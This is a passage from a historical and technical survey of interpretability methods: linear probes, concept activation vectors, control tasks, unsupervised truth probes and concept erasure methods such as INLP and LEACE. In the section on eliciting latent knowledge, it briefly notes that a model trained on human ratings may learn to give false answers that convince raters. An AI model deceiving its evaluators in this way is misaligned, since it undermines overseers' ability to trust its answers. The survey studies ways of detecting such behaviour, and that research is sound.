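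*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) made "probe" the standard name for a linear classifier on a hidden layer. Alain and Bengio studied image networks "to better understand the dynamics inside a neural network", and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. On ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99 per cent of the time. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 94 per cent after the first block of layers and 31 per cent after the last. Training had directly pushed only the final layer to make the categories linearly separable, so the improvement across earlier layers was a by-product.

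Alain and Bengio also used probes to find faults in networks. They built a 128-layer network, far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network then learned its task, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped layers. The training loss alone would not have revealed this.

In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema set out "to test hypotheses on which strategy a trained neural network is effectively following". They trained a small recurrent network to work out expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), which it read one symbol at a time. The network could use a recursive strategy, which solves the innermost bracket first and so holds −1 after reading the 3. It could also use a cumulative strategy,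 which keeps a running total and holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at the same point. The researchers trained a linear probe for each strategy to predict its intermediate values. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. The cumulative strategy was not an exact match, since its probe did poorly on expressions with brackets nested on the right.

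Hupkes and colleagues used probes to identify an algorithm, which complicates the distinction between top-down work and reverse-engineering. In the same paper, they read the algorithm of a simpler network from its weights. That network had two-dimensional vectors, and they could follow how one matrix moved numbers and operators into separate regions, added them and squashed the result. They turned to probes because reading the weights became impractical in larger networks. So language researchers had tried both methods before the reverse-engineering programme began, and regarded probing as the one that would scale.

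### Was the idea borrowed from brain research?

Neuroscientists had been training pattern classifiers on brain scans since the early 2000s to identify what a person was seeing or reading. Probing uses the same logic. Köhn, Adi and colleagues, Alain and Bengio, and Hupkes and colleagues cite none of this work, so the citations give little support to the idea that probing came from it, though the similarity makes that plausible.

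The exception is *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, in which Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) wrote that their method resembled the decoding of human brain activity in studies of language understanding. This comparison doesn't prove that they took the method from neuroscience, and they also cited a 2015 paper by Gupta and colleagues that had used classifiers on word vectors. They wanted to test whether a sentence vector captures who did what to whom, and kept the vocabulary constant so that a classifier could not succeed by spotting words. With averaged word vectors, a classifier could tell perfectly whether a sentence contained the word "school", but did no better than chance at telling whether the school was performing the action. With a recurrent model's vectors, accuracy on the second task was 91 per cent.

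In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues used a design from a method that King and Dehaene had published in 2014 for studying how mental representations change over time. They trained a separate probe at each word of a sentence and tested it at all the others, to see whether a language model stored whether the subject was singular or plural in the same form throughout.

The dates suggest instead that several groups arrived at the idea independently. Shi and colleagues, Adi and colleagues, Ettinger and colleagues, Alain and Bengio, and Hupkes's group (in a workshop version of the later paper) all published between August and December 2016. Adi and colleagues cited none of the other four, and Alain and Bengio cited none of the language papers. The closest precedent Alain and Bengio acknowledged was a 2011 paper by Montavon and colleagues, who had also fitted linear classifiers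 layer by layer, after a non-linear transformation of the activations. By Merton's standard, this is a strong case of multiple discovery. The groups could not all have learned the idea from circuits research, which did not yet exist.

### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues at Google (2017) used the direction formed by a probe's weights to explain the decisions of image classifiers. They were dissatisfied with saliency maps, which explain one image at a time and only in terms of pixels. They wanted a method that people with little expertise could use for any concept they cared about, on a whole class of images, without retraining the model.

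To find out whether stripes matter to a network's judgement that a picture shows a zebra, the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets at some layer. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary, scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector for "striped". If g(h) is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activation h at that layer, then the sensitivity of the score to stripes is

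S = ∇g(h) · v

S is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves along v. The concept's score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from 0.5.

In two widely used image classifiers, stripes mattered for recognizing zebras and the color red for recognizing fire engines. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", though neither network had gender among its labels. Thirty pictures from an image search were enough to show that arms influenced predictions of the class "dumbbell".

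Kim and colleagues also tested their method in an experiment where they knew the right answer. They trained networks on pictures with captions printed on them, some of them wrong, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The concept scores closely tracked this reliance. Fifty online workers, shown saliency maps instead of concept scores, correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers also checked concept scores against doctors' knowledge. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, one type of lesion had too much influence on the diagnosis of mild cases, and the model did often mistake these cases for moderate ones.

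The formula for S gives the effect of a very small push along v, so the method is close to steering. The method takes a derivative, whereas steering adds the whole vector and runs the rest of the network. Both require only the direction and a working model.

In their acknowledgements, Kim and colleagues thank Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert for code that generates images to excite a chosen neuron or direction, which they used to check that their vectors looked right. They also thank a "Christopher", presumably Olah, for sharing early work on attributing decisions to meaningful channels. They name Nicholas Carlini's experiments with linear classifiers as a motivation, and cite Alain and Bengio, word vectors and image generators as support for treating directions as concepts. So they had some help from people who later founded the reverse-engineering programme, but the paper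 appeared in November 2017, and the help came from visualisation work that preceded circuits.

### Trees, control tasks and what a probe learns

A yes-or-no property needs only one direction, but grammar has a more complicated structure. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for entire parse trees, which connect each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The dog that chased the cats barked", the words "dog" and "barked" are one step apart in the tree, while "cats" and "barked" are three steps apart despite being neighbours. The structural probe is a matrix B, trained so that the squared distance

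d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

is close to the number of steps between words i and j. Linking the words that are nearest to each other after this transformation then gives an estimate of the tree.

The method recovered 82.5 per cent of the links from Google's language model BERT and 77 per cent from the earlier model ELMo. It recovered about 60 per cent from a network with ELMo's design but random weights. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) describes how Chi and colleagues later extended the method to a multilingual version of BERT and 11 languages.

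The random network's 60 per cent points to the main objection to probing. A probe trains on labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself from any activations that reveal which words are present. There had been signs of this since 2016. Alain and Bengio found that a probe's error in recognising handwritten digits fell from 8 to 2 per cent over the layers of an untrained network. Adi and colleagues got 70 per cent accuracy on their word-order test using averaged word vectors, although averaging destroys the order. When they gave the classifier only the two words whose order it had to predict, without the sentence vector, accuracy fell by only about three points, because the classifier had mostly learned which words tend to come first in English.

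Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For each real task, they made a control task with the same inputs but random answers. In the control for part of speech, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Nothing in the language model can encode these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

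On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real tags but made the probe far better at memorising, so the probe's accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity could also change which layer looked best. With a linear probe, the second layer scored 96.6 per cent on the real tags, slightly below the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points.

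These results favour simple probes, but Pimentel and colleagues argued the opposite in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). If probing is meant to estimate how much information activations contain about a property, a weak probe gives a poor estimate, and researchers should use the best one they can train. They concluded that, by this measure, BERT adds no information about grammar, because it computes its activations from the text and they cannot contain more information than the text does.

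Alain and Bengio had faced the same puzzle in 2016, when they asked why later layers score better although no layer can add information about the input. They answered that networks make information easier to use, and compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would warn someone in time to escape. Voita and Titov measured this ease of use in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They computed how many bits one person would need to send the labels to another who already had the activations. If a probe memorises random tags, the message is long even if the probe ends up accurate, because it must first be trained on many examples. Their measure therefore penalises memorisation without requiring the researcher to choose a weak probe.

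None of these measures shows whether the network uses what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models can encode a linguistic property well above chance even when it doesn't help with the task they were trained on. To test whether a network uses a property, researchers have to intervene on the network's representations.

Giulianelli and colleagues had done so in 2018, a year before the control tasks. They studied a recurrent language model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences with misleading nouns in between, such as "the estimates of the economist". Probes could read the subject's number from the upper layer's hidden state with 90 per cent accuracy when the model went on to choose the right verb, but only 62 per cent when it chose wrongly. The trouble often began at the subject itself. So they stopped the model just after the subject,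 computed the probe's error E relative to the correct number, and changed the activation slightly to reduce it:

h ← h − η ∇E, with η = 0.5

The model then processed the rest of each sentence, and its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on natural sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense ones. The method needs the correct answer in advance, so it was not a practical way to improve the model, but the gain implies that the model used the information the probe detected. Giulianelli and colleagues had also steered a language model with a probe's gradient, 16 months before Dathathri and colleagues did so to control topic and tone. Later researchers did the opposite with amnesic probing, which removes a property and measures how much the model's performance drops.

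### Looking for truth without labels

AI safety researchers took up probes because they worried about the limits of human supervision. A language model that imitates human writing will reproduce human mistakes, and one trained on people's ratings of its answers may learn to give false answers that convince the raters. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which means recovering what a model has learned even when people cannot check its answers. Training an ordinary probe for truth requires labels, which people cannot supply for questions they cannot answer.

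In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (December 2022), Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a probe that needs no labels, Contrast-Consistent Search. It relies on a property of truth that many other features lack, namely that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and records the model's activation for each. It then subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and does the same for "no", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word is there. Finally it fits a linear probe p that minimises the average over all questions of

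L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises the probe when its probabilities for the two answers do not add up to one. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. With p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25. The probability that the answer is "yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), here 0.85. The loss stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so someone has to decide which end of the direction means "true".

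Across six models and ten datasets, the method averaged about 71 per cent accuracy, compared with about 67 per cent for asking the models directly. Its accuracy also varied half as much with the wording of the question. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers into the prompt to mislead one model, the accuracy of the model's own answers dropped by up to 9.5 points, but the probe's accuracy did not drop.

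Later critics mostly questioned whether the probe had found knowledge or some other feature that happens to be consistent. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that for any way of dividing the questions into two groups, some classifier that tracks the division achieves the lowest possible loss. The proof does not guarantee that this classifier is linear, so they also ran experiments. When they added a random word, "banana" or "shed", to each question, the probe often learned to detect the word. When the text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe often learned to predict her opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that several kinds of truth probe failed to generalise even to simple negated sentences.

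The loss function may also matter less than the paired texts. Burns and colleagues reported that a simpler method worked almost as well. It subtracts the activations for the "yes" and "no" versions of each question and takes the direction along which the differences vary most. This resembles the vector arithmetic of 2015, but uses yes-and-no pairs instead of faces with and without a smile.

Contrast-Consistent Search is the only probe here that appeared late enough to have been influenced by reverse-engineering, almost three years after *Zoom In*. Its developers worked in a community where interest in model internals was growing, partly because of circuits research, and that may have encouraged them. But the method needs only paired texts, recorded activations and a linear classifier, and its developers said they were motivated by the limits of human supervision. The companies that later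 used probes on deployed models mostly went back to training them on labelled examples.

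## 2016–2023: Concept erasure from word vectors to LEACE

Concept erasure began with word vectors, because the arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen" also reproduces stereotypes.

### Taking gender out of word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that word vectors trained on Google News completed the analogy in their title with "homemaker". They worried about software built on such vectors. A search for computer science students, for example, might rank John's web page above Mary's even if the pages differed only in the name.

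Their remedy has three steps.

1. Subtract the vectors in ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and find the single direction g, of length one, that best accounts for the ten differences.
2. Subtract from every word that should be neutral its component along g, w ← w − (w·g)g, and rescale the result to length one.
3. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g. Every neutral word is then equally far from both.

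Words like "queen" have to keep their gender, so Bolukbasi and colleagues picked out 218 words that are gendered by definition. They then trained a linear classifier, in effect a linear probe, on the word vectors to recognise such words, and used it to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words in the vocabulary.

To test it, they generated 150 analogies to "she is to he" and had ten online workers judge each one. A majority saw a gender stereotype in 19 per cent of the analogies from the original vectors and in 6 per cent of those from the edited ones. The female counterpart of "doctor" was "nurse" in the original vectors and "physician" in the edited ones. Scores on three standard tests of word vectors changed by at most 0.4 points.

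Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that Ben Schmidt, a historian, had independently removed gender from word vectors before them. For his October 2015 blog post *Rejecting the gender binary*, Schmidt trained vectors on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers, then subtracted from every word's vector its components along "he" minus "she" and "man" minus "woman". In the edited space, "guy" was about the sixth-nearest word to "she", up from 1,826th. Schmidt wanted to know what a language's network of meanings would look like if no patterns in it followed gender, while Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to prevent discrimination. Both had started from Mikolov's analogies, and neither could have drawn on circuits research, which was still two years away.

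The method removes the direction g completely, but Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that gender information survives elsewhere in the vectors. They took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words according to the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and sorted them into two clusters with an algorithm that was given no gender labels. The clusters matched the words' bias for 99.9 per cent of words with the original vectors and 92.5 per cent with the edited ones. They also trained a non-linear classifier to predict bias, using 1,000 biased words, and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98 per cent before the edit and 89 per cent after.

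Most pairs of words stay about as close as they were, because the edit removes only one of 300 directions. "Nurse" no longer lies closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg pointed out that a program for screening job applicants could learn from such groupings to prefer men. In their view, g indicates a word's gender bias but does not determine it. A better method would have to search for any gender information a classifier could detect.

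### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, did this with iterative nullspace projection, usually shortened to INLP. Gonen and Goldberg were both on the team. Earlier researchers had either projected out directions chosen by hand or trained a network against an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the protected property. Adversarial training is hard to get right, and Elazar and Goldberg had found in 2018 that a fresh classifier could often still recover the property afterwards. INLP takes the projection from one approach and the search for whatever a classifier can find from the other:

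1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors, and call its weights w.
2. Remove each vector's component along w: x ← x − ((w·x)/(w·w)) w. The classifier now gives every vector the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and remove its direction as well.
4. Continue until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.

The vectors that score zero under w form its nullspace, which gives the method its name. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the whole series can be combined into a single projection and applied to new data. With more than two labels, a classifier has one set of weights per label, so each round removes several directions.

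A linear classifier could at first tell male-biased from female-biased word vectors every time, with the words labelled by their original bias. Its accuracy fell to 54.4 per cent after ten rounds of erasure and to 49.3 per cent, no better than chance, after 35. Removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as "woman" minus "man", only lowered it to 80.7 per cent, so the vectors evidently also encode gender in ways that people would not think to list. A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85 per cent of the time after all 35 rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this because their method targeted only linear classifiers.

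They then turned to sentence vectors from BERT and trained a classifier on 393,423 short web biographies to predict each person's profession. Such a classifier is biased if it recognises, say, male surgeons more reliably than female ones. Across 28 professions, INLP used 300 classifiers to reduce the typical gap between men and women from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent.

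### Does a model use what a probe finds?

Two months later, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and two colleagues applied INLP to test whether a model uses what a probe detects. They removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Since almost any large edit does some damage, they compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for the last layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict, a setting in which it normally scores 94 per cent.

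| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
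| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe identified where phrases start with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent from guessing, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. The last layer evidently does not use it, although an earlier layer may. Removing broad part of speech did harm its predictions, and BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" in some sentences with "rotate", "say" and "final". When BERT had to predict hidden words from their context, removing part of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 per cent, but its accuracy on nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent.

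Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between a probe's accuracy for a property and the damage from removing that property. They tested only six properties, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, but the result for phrases is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property.

The results for grammatical relations are much harder to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions. When the researchers gave BERT the correct grammatical relations back and retrained its output layer, accuracy rose only to 74 per cent, so the removal had destroyed other information too. Doing the same for broad part of speech restored accuracy completely.

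Later layers can also recompute a property that was erased at one layer. After the researchers removed broad part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal when BERT's input words were unmasked. A proper test would have to erase the property at every layer, but INLP removed too many dimensions for that.

### Fewer directions

INLP is wasteful because each round chooses the direction that suits the current classifier, which need not be the direction whose removal would do most to stop the next one. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Twiton, Goldberg and Cotterell therefore looked for the best projection directly. Their method, R-LACE, treats erasure as a game between an eraser, who chooses the projection P, and a classifier, who then chooses the weights θ:

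max over P, min over θ, of the average loss ℓ(θ·Px, z)

Here z is the true label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The eraser must make even the best classifier do badly. Ravfogel's team solved some cases of the game exactly. For the rest they used gradient descent, which made the method slow and did not guarantee perfect erasure. They also considered only orthogonal projections, which move each point to the nearest point in the remaining space.

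*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) used a cruder method, removing a single direction, the difference in means between the two classes. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it disturbed the neighbourhoods of unrelated words less. INLP still did better on a standard test of stereotyped associations. The paper showed by experiment that a single projection is enough, but did not prove it.

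### Why equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), supplied the proof and used it to find the smallest edit that works. They count an edit as successful if no linear classifier can then predict the concept with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss is used to train it. They call this condition linear guardedness. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the separate predictions. The losses normally used to train probes are convex.

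They proved that activations are linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean.

If all classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess. Replacing a classifier's predictions for each class with their average cannot raise the total loss, because the loss is convex. Because the classifier is linear, that average equals its prediction at the class mean. All classes share one mean, so the averaged predictions are the same for every class and amount to a constant guess.

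Suppose two classes, labelled 0 and 1, have different mean activations μ₀ and μ₁, and let p be the share of examples in class 1. A probe trained with the usual logistic loss can start from the best constant guess, with all its weights at zero and only its bias fitted. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is then −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), so a small step along the difference in means lowers the loss, which means the activations were not guarded. If the means are equal, this gradient is zero and the probe cannot improve on the constant guess.

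The difference between the class means is proportional to the covariance between the activations and the label: Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). The means are therefore equal exactly when every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the label. This holds for any number of classes, with one column of covariances per class.

The guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. Suppose three quarters of class A lie at −1 and one quarter at 3, while three quarters of class B lie at 1 and one quarter at −3. Both classes average zero, so the concept is linearly guarded. Yet the rule "negative means A" is right 75 per cent of the time. Training with a convex loss will not produce this rule, because the penalty for the distant points outweighs the gain on the others.

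### The smallest edit that works

An edit of the form r(x) = Ax + b changes the covariance with the concept from Σ_XZ to AΣ_XZ, so it guards the concept if and only if AΣ_XZ = 0. Many matrices A satisfy this, including one that sets everything to zero. Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance between the old and new vectors. Their solution is

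r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

where E[x] is the mean activation, W = Σ_XX^(−1/2) is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and P projects onto the columns of WΣ_XZ. The formula works in four steps.

1. Subtract the mean activation and apply W. This rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions and its coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Apply P to keep only the part that covaries with the concept. In whitened data, two weighted sums of the coordinates are uncorrelated exactly when their weight vectors are at right angles, so this part contains all the linear information about the concept and what remains contains none.
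3. Apply W⁺ to return to the original scale.
4. Subtract the result from x.

Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of whitened ones. Dropping the part of that sum that covaries with the concept leaves the closest approximation to the coordinate that is uncorrelated with the concept, for the same reason that a least-squares regression leaves the smallest possible residual. The same solution is best for every measure of distance defined by an inner product.

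A two-dimensional case shows how this differs from the older methods. Let the activations have mean zero, with variance 4 along the first coordinate, variance 1 along the second and no correlation between them. The concept is balanced and coded −1 or +1, and Σ_XZ = (1, 0.5). The class means are then (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Whitening halves the first coordinate, so W = diag(0.5, 1) and WΣ_XZ = (0.5, 0.5). P is the 2 × 2 matrix with 0.5 in every place, which gives

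W⁺PW = [[0.5, 1], [0.25, 0.5]]

LEACE therefore subtracts (0.5x₁ + x₂)(1, 0.5) from each activation. At the class mean (1, 0.5), the factor 0.5x₁ + x₂ equals 1, so the edit moves that mean to zero, and it does the same to the other class mean. The mean squared change is (0.25 × 4 + 1) × 1.25 = 2.5.

| Edit | What it subtracts from x | Class means afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
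| One round of INLP | 0.2(x₁ + 2x₂)(1, 2) | ±(0.6, −0.3) | 1.6 |
| Two rounds of INLP | Everything | Both zero | 5 |
| Orthogonal projection of the difference in means | 0.8(x₁ + 0.5x₂)(1, 0.5) | Both zero | 3.4 |
| LEACE | (0.5x₁ + x₂)(1, 0.5) | Both zero | 2.5 |

INLP has trouble here because a classifier fitted by least squares has weights proportional to (1, 2), with more weight on the second coordinate because it has less unrelated variation. Removing that direction leaves the means apart, so a second classifier still succeeds, and removing its direction too leaves nothing. The orthogonal projection and LEACE both move points along the difference in means, but they calculate how far to move each point differently. LEACE relies less on the noisy first coordinate, so it disturbs the points less.

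If the label z of every example is known when the edit is made, the change can be even smaller. Belrose and colleagues showed that subtracting what a regression on the label predicts, here (1, 0.5)z, is enough, which gives a change of only 1.25. In practice the label is usually missing at that stage, and the standard formula requires it only for fitting.

The proof also showed that some older methods achieve linear guardedness, which their inventors had not been able to prove. Haghighatkhah's single projection always achieves it, and spectral attribute removal and a fair version of principal component analysis do so with suitable settings.

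### From one layer to all of them

Belrose and colleagues first removed gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies. LEACE was the only method to reduce a linear gender classifier to chance accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but took around a hundred times as long. After erasure, a profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited vectors recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but widened the gap to 0.158. Gender was still linearly guarded, so guarding it reduced the gap but did not remove it.

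They then repeated the amnesic probing of part of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a classifier able to beat guessing. INLP harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its greatest effect at layer 11. This suggests that much of the damage INLP did in the middle layers came from the size of the edit. Elazar and colleagues had also found layer 11 to be the most important for part of speech when BERT could see the words, because they subtracted the effect of removing random directions, which corrected for at least some of the damage caused by the edit's size.

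The new experiment was concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. An edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so the procedure works through the layers in order, fitting each edit on activations already changed by the earlier edits. At some layers of some models, repeated edits made the activations grow without limit. Blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection fixed this. The blend still guards the concept because any weighted average of two guarding matrices is also a guarding matrix.

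Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, three from Meta's LLaMA family and four from EleutherAI's Pythia family, and measured how many bits each needed to encode a byte of text (lower is better). The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA needed 0.69 bits normally, 0.69 after random erasure, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after spectral attribute removal. Results for the other models were similar. The team concluded that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that a less careful method would have overstated this reliance.

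LEACE may also overstate how much a model relies on a concept. Guessing tokens from their frequency alone gives a loss of 2.66 bits per byte on the text used for Pythia, but three of the four scrubbed Pythia models had higher losses, up to 3.57. A model that had lost only its knowledge of grammar should still be able to use word frequencies. The scrubbed models' later layers were probably receiving activations unlike any that occurred in training. Belrose and colleagues called for tests with narrower concepts than part of speech.

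### Where LEACE came from

LEACE clearly descends from INLP, amnesic probing and R-LACE, and Ravfogel worked on all four. His 2023 work with Goldberg and Cotterell introduced the notion of guardedness that LEACE generalized. The biographies and the measure of bias come from fairness research. The stated motives are to stop classifiers from using gender or race, and to see how a model behaves without a concept. INLP appeared in April 2020, one month after *Zoom In*, too soon for the essay to have prompted it. The INLP and amnesic probing papers discuss earlier research on fairness, adversarial training and probing, but not on circuits.

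By 2023 work on concept erasure had some contact with the reverse-engineering programme. Belrose and Stella Biderman worked at EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, and an overlapping group there had just produced the tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens. To justify using a linear method on deep networks, Belrose and colleagues cited three works as evidence that networks represent features in linear subspaces. Two came from the programme: Elhage and colleagues' account of transformers, and a post by Nanda about a network trained on the board game Othello. These gave them a reason to expect scrubbing to work on language models. The formula and the theorem did not come from the programme, since the formula requires only means and covariances and the theorem's proof does not involve neural networks.

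The name "concept scrubbing" resembles that of causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about circuits that Redwood Research published in December 2022. Causal scrubbing swaps activations between inputs that are equivalent under a hypothesis, whereas concept scrubbing removes a direction that covaries with labels. Belrose and colleagues cite 44 works, none of them about causal scrubbing, and present their procedure as a way around a limitation of amnesic probing, which could edit only one layer at a time. The researchers who collected the biographies in 2019 had already used the word "scrubbed" for a version without names and pronouns. Causal scrubbing may still have suggested the name to people at EleutherAI, who could easily have heard of it, but there is no evidence that it supplied the idea.

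### Leakage within groups

Equal means over a whole dataset do not imply equal means within each part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that a classifier might be unable to recover gender across all professions together but still recover it among nurses. In their fairness experiments, they therefore trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession, chosen at random for each round.

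He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that one often cannot have both kinds of protection. In their main case, a hospital shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube. Chest tubes treat pneumothorax, so the two tend to occur together.

Suppose an edit has made the means equal within each diagnosis. Patients with pneumothorax then average m₁ and patients without it m₀, with or without a tube. If a share q₁ of the patients with tubes have pneumothorax, and a share q₀ of those without tubes, the means of these two groups of patients differ by

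(q₁ − q₀)(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if tubes and pneumothorax are unrelated or the mean vectors for the diagnoses no longer differ. So as long as the tube and the diagnosis are associated, an eraser that equalises the means over all patients must either destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the tube detectable among patients who share a diagnosis.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, the set of face photographs that White and others had used, with four image models. Information about the protected attribute remained within task groups for every model. On the X-rays, tubes were still detectable within each diagnosis, even though an attacker who saw only the edited vectors did worse than one who simply guessed from the diagnosis. A hospital that checked only the attacker's overall performance would be wrongly reassured. He and colleagues' own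 variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, and leakage within diagnoses stayed inside a preset margin relative to LEACE. The means are exactly equal only on the data used to fit the edit.

Another successor, SPLINCE (2025), keeps the linear guarantee over the whole dataset and preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. By the same argument, it must leave some leakage within task groups whenever the concept and the task are associated.

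Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, try to separate concepts before erasing one of them. They measure how entangled two concepts are by removing one with LEACE and checking how much a probe's accuracy on the other drops. They then transform the vectors to reduce this entanglement and apply an existing eraser. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 21.89 points on average, with about the same level of leakage.

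### Erasing what a linear classifier cannot see

Linear guardedness does not protect against nonlinear classifiers. If one class lies at −1 and 1 and the other at 0, both have mean zero, but squaring the numbers separates them. The small network that recovered gender 85 per cent of the time after INLP must have relied on some structure like this.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) adapts INLP to this problem by replacing the linear classifier with a neural network. If f(x) is the network's score, positive for one class and negative for the other, each round moves every vector by

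x ← x − f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²

This is a step towards the boundary between the network's predicted classes. For a linear f it is the same projection as in INLP. With a neural network the direction varies from point to point, so the method doesn't remove whole dimensions. But each round targets one particular classifier, and another classifier may find information that the round missed. Erasure with kernel methods, which look for curved boundaries of a chosen type, had the same problem, because edits that worked against one kernel did not generalise well to others.

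Belrose and colleagues suspect there is no general solution. Activations could in principle contain a concept in encrypted form. Someone who didn't know how the activations were produced then couldn't find the concept, let alone remove it without damaging the rest.

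## 2020–2026: The logit lens and its successors

The logit lens doesn't require the labelled examples usually needed to fit a probe or an eraser, because it reuses a matrix that the language model already contains. A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced it in August 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where many people interested in AI safety publish. Nostalgebraist got the idea from working with GPT-2 and had not seen anyone else report it.

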